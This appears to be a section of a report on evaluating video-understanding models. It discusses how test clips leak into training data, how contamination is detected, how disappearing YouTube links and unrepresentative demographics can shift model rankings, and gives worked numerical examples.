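### Test clips in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data include test videos or their labels. Training data collected from the web may contain a test clip along with its title, subtitles or comments. This can raise a model's score, and it can change the ranking if only some models were trained on the clip. But training on a clip doesn't always reveal the answer to a question about it. The title "Grandma's lemon cake" helps answer what a woman is baking, but not how many eggs she cracks.

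Testers who have access to the training data can search it for the test items. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) checked three test sets for vision-language models against three public training collections. In the worst cases, 84% of a test set's images and 33% of its image-text pairs had a close match in a training collection. The study counted two images as a match if an automatic similarity score exceeded 0.9, so some matches may be different pictures of similar things. These percentages also don't show how much the overlap raised any model's score.

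Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so testers look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One method, min-k%, measures the probability a language model assigns to the least likely words in a text. If even those words are fairly probable, the text may have been in the training data, or it may just be simple. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection in language models and used case studies to show that some of the methods' assumptions can be wrong.

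The Video-Index audit includes min-k% and a search for the exact questions in Dolma, a text collection published in 2024. The search found 14% of the sampled Video-MME questions, but it also found 100% of the questions from ReactHuman, a test set released in 2026. Dolma predates ReactHuman, so those matches must come from common wording. Song and colleagues therefore treat such signs as indirect evidence.

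*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that existing detectors often fail on vision-language models. It proposes testing a model on altered versions of the original items. A model that understands an item should still get the altered version right, but one that memorised the original answer is likely to fail. The method doesn't require knowing which data leaked. Using it on video would probably mean editing the clips without making the items harder. As with Ro-Bench's edited videos, traces left by the editing software could lower the score of a model that had memorised nothing.

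Testers can also check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on videos posted before and after its training ended. Suppose it scores 80% on the earlier videos and 70% on the later ones. The later videos may be harder, so the tester also needs a model whose training ended before any of the videos were posted. If that model scores 65% on the earlier videos and 62% on the later ones, difficulty explains about 3 points of the first model's 10-point drop. Contamination may explain the other 7, provided that the extra difficulty affects both models equally.

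### Test sets that share questions

A developer who keeps one test set out of training can still contaminate it by training on another that shares its videos. In the Video-Index sample, about a tenth of the items use a video that also appears in another test set. To measure how much shared questions could help, Song and colleagues gave attackers other test questions and their answers, but never the video. The table shows how many percentage points above guessing the best attacker scored.

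| Test set | With answers from the same test set | With answers from other test sets too |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 18.5 | 31.1 |
| LVBench | 4.4 | 38.2 |
| VideoEval-Pro | 7.1 | 68.4 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 11.7 | 11.8 |

A text-only model that looks up similar questions in the other test sets reaches about 93% accuracy on VideoEval-Pro. A video model whose training data included those test sets could gain in the same way by remembering the answers. On Video-MME-v2, looking up similar questions adds almost nothing to accuracy, probably because its questions are new.

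### Keeping a test set unseen

*Video-MME-v2* uses mostly recent videos to reduce contamination. More than 80% date from 2025 or later, and nearly 40% from after October 2025. It also excludes classic films, television programmes and the best-known videos of leading influencers. Using recent videos helps only with models trained before the videos appeared, so the benefit will disappear as developers train new ones. A recent upload can also contain old footage.

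Testers can keep the labels private, as in WildDash's hidden test, but the clips themselves are still exposed if they remain on YouTube. Keeping the videos private as well is safer, but then the tester has to run every model. If a model is available only through a company's servers, the tester has to send the company the test videos and trust it not to train on them.

Models can't have been trained on newly filmed video, because nobody has posted it. But filming costs money, and commissioned video differs from casual video. Once the new video is published, later models can be trained on it.

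### Videos that disappear

Datasets that contain links instead of video files shrink when uploaders delete a video or make it private. About 3% of CROWD's uploads were already unavailable to its own team.

Missing clips usually have little effect on a score, unless they are unusual. If 10% of the clips are missing, and a model gets 80% of the rest right but would get only 70% of the missing ones, its accuracy on the original test set would be 79%.

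Missing clips can raise or lower the score, depending on which ones are missing. They are unlikely to be random, because people may delete embarrassing family videos sooner than companies delete adverts. If hard clips disappear more often, later models will seem better than earlier ones.

When two studies report similar scores, losing a small share of the test clips between them can change which model appears better. Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 clips right in the first study, or 80.0%. By the time of the second study, 100 clips have disappeared, and model B scores 80.8% on the remaining 900. If A was right on 71 of the missing clips, it was right on 729 of the remaining 900, or 81.0%, so A did better than B on the clips both models were tested on.

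Scoring both models on the same surviving clips gives a fair comparison. If researchers publish clip identifiers and each model's answer to every item, others can recalculate old scores on the remaining clips without rerunning the old models. Lost training clips are harder to correct for, because a model trained later on the same list has less data to learn from.

### Whose videos are in the test

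*Video-MME-v2* used view counts as a sign of quality. About 94% of its videos have more than 1,000 views, and the median is 355,000. Since most YouTube videos get far fewer views, the test leaves out nearly all the video that people post for friends and family. This could raise or lower scores, because popular videos are probably sharper and better lit but may also have more complicated plots and editing.

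A test set's geography can change the ranking of models. In Zendel and colleagues' comparison of street datasets, the model trained on Cityscapes scored best on that dataset's mostly German streets but scored below the Mapillary model on worldwide images. Location alone may not explain the reversal, because the datasets also differ in cameras and label rules. Still, a buyer who saw only the Cityscapes results would choose the wrong model for use in other countries.

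Changing the share of test clips from each country can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is right on 90% of clips from the United States and 60% of clips from India, while model B is right on 85% and 75%. If nine tenths of the clips are American and the rest are Indian, A scores 87% overall and B scores 84%. With equal numbers from each country, A scores 75% and B scores 80%.

A test set with too few people from one group can hide a failure in the same way. The deepfake detector CapsuleForensics, which did much worse on Asian faces than on white ones, would score well on a test set of mostly white faces. That score would greatly overstate its accuracy on a platform whose users are mostly Asian. Language has a similar effect when a model relies on speech or subtitles, and the Video-Index audit covers only English test sets.

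Skin tone and income are harder to check because uploads rarely include information about either. Testers who recruit people to film can ask them about both. A model that learned what cooking looks like from fitted kitchens may make mistakes on a kitchen with an open fire, but testers can't measure this without knowing what kinds of homes the clips show.

Comparing groups also requires enough clips from each. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 50 independent clips from richer homes and 70% of 50 from poorer ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 150 clips from each group, the margin would be just under 10 points.
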